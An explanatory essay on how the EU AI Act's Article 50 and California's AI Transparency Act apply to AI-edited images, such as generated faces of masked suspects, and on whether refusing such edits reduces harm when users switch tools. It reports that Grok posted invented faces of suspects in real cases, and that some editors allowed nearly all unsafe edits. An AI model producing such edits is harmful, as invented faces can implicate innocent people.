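Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-made or AI-altered content. General-purpose systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026). Deployers, meaning organisations and people who use AI other than for purely personal purposes, have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

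The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they distinguish between edits much as selective refusal does. Providers needn't mark minor lightening, sharpening for clarity or the blurring of faces. They must mark "substantial facial modification", and the insertion or removal of people or objects when this changes the picture's meaning. Providers would therefore have to mark a picture edited to unmask a robber, but not one edited only to blur a bystander's face. Generative sharpening of a 40-pixel face doesn't clearly fit either group. It ought to count as substantial, since the result is a different face, but a provider could cite the exemption for sharpening.

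The definition of a deepfake also fits these pictures better than OpenAI's rule on likeness does. It includes realistic people who could plausibly exist and doesn't require intent to deceive, so it covers an invented face requested in good faith.

The gap is in who has to label it. Suppose the events of the Kirk case happened in the EU now that the December deadline has passed:

- The user who asked Grok for a clearer face would be exempt if he acted in a purely personal capacity, even if he posted the result on social media. He would lose the exemption if he regularly earned money from such posts.
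- The sheriff's office would not be a deployer, because it only passed on a picture that somebody else had made.
- X would not be a deployer merely for hosting the picture. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but doesn't read Article 50 as requiring it.
- Grok's provider would have to add a machine-readable mark, but not a visible one.

A false face could therefore reach millions of people without Article 50 requiring anyone to label it visibly. Grok may be an exception, because it publishes pictures itself as replies, so its owner could arguably count as a deployer. EBU (2026), the alliance of public broadcasters, considerably overstates the rule when it reports that the EU now requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content.

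Police get an exception where the law authorises them to use AI to investigate crime. That exception would not clearly cover an officer who uses ChatGPT to improve a drug photo for the department's Facebook page.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* says it covers providers that have at least a million users and whose tools are accessible in the state. They must offer the public a detector for content their systems made or edited, which includes edited investigation images. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 companies in August, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and Grok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had one that recognised all of its own images. Compliance may have improved since, but a detector helps only people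 who already doubt a picture.

Neither of these transparency rules requires an AI image editor to refuse an edit, and both have limited force over open-weight tools. The European Commission applies Article 50 to free and open-source systems, such as a finished editing app, but not to a bare model published for others to build on. A person who downloads such a model and runs it at home may get a picture with no mark.

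### Do refused users switch tools?

Unrestricted tools are easy to find. In EditSafetyBench, the downloaded Qwen editor refused nothing, and Alibaba's online version, which needs no technical skill, allowed about 93% of the edits with unsafe instructions. If a share s of refused users get the same edit elsewhere, and their pictures do as much harm as the refused ones would have, refusal prevents at most 1 − s of the harm.

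Two more numbers make this more realistic. The safeguard catches only a share c of harmful edits, and a picture from another tool may do only a fraction r of the harm it would have done:

harm prevented = c(1 − s × r)

The table uses the 81% catch rate from the earlier two-stage example. The values of s and r are invented.

| Refused users who switch (s) | Harm prevented if switched edits do equal harm (r = 1) | Harm prevented if they do 30% as much (r = 0.3) |
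|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 76% |
| 50% | 41% | 69% |
| 90% | 8% | 59% |

In the best-known cases, r was probably below 1. In the Kirk, Good and Guthrie cases, people used an editor built into the network where the pictures spread. A user could reply to a photo, and Grok would post a generated face in the same thread. Anyone using a separate tool has to save the photo, upload it, download the result and post it. Many people would still do that for a shocking crime, but fewer than with a built-in editor, and their pictures would appear later. For an account with two million followers, r is probably close to 1 whichever tool made the picture.

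Famous cases are also harder to protect because one false face can be enough to do harm. Suppose an editor refuses 20 people who want to unmask the same suspect, and each has a 10% chance of switching to an unrestricted tool. The chance that at least one of them produces a face is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only one neighbour wants to unmask a man on a doorbell camera, the chance is 10%. Refusal may therefore do the most good in obscure local cases, although those are the cases where an editor has the most trouble recognising the picture. The wording of a request to remove a mask still makes it easy to spot. In a famous case, refusal still reduces the number of invented faces in circulation, and so the number of strangers who resemble one.

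The people who switch also differ from those who don't. Someone who wants to frame a neighbour will keep looking for a tool, but someone who thinks AI can see through a scarf may give up once told that it can't. A refusal that gives a reason should therefore have a lower s than a bare error message.

The best argument for the warn-and-mark view is that a refusal may send users to a tool that marks nothing, while an invisible watermark gives most of them no reason to leave. If s were 90% and r close to 1, refusing would leave nearly as many false faces online and make them harder to trace. If s were 20%, the loss of traceability would be small compared with the number of false faces prevented. Since few viewers currently see the marks, a developer would need evidence of a high s before relying on marks alone.

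A company can't measure s, the share of refused users who switch to another tool, from its own logs, because they show when a user rewords a request but not when he opens another website. Researchers could estimate s in a trial by giving volunteers a still from a staged robbery and an editor that refuses to unmask the suspect, then recording who goes to another tool. About 385 refused volunteers would be enough to measure s to within five percentage points, although people may try harder when the crime is real.

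Researchers could make a second estimate of s from real cases. When an AI editor starts refusing, they could use perceptual hashes to find altered copies of police stills and compare the numbers before and after. Suppose the refusing editor's pictures fall from 80 per case to 10, while those from all other sources rise from 20 to 41. The other sources have then replaced 21 of the 70 missing pictures, which suggests that s is about 30%. This would take dozens of cases, because they differ so much in publicity. When Grok began ignoring requests to uncover faces in the Epstein photos, a quicker check would have been to see whether the 14 users it ignored posted an uncovered face anyway.
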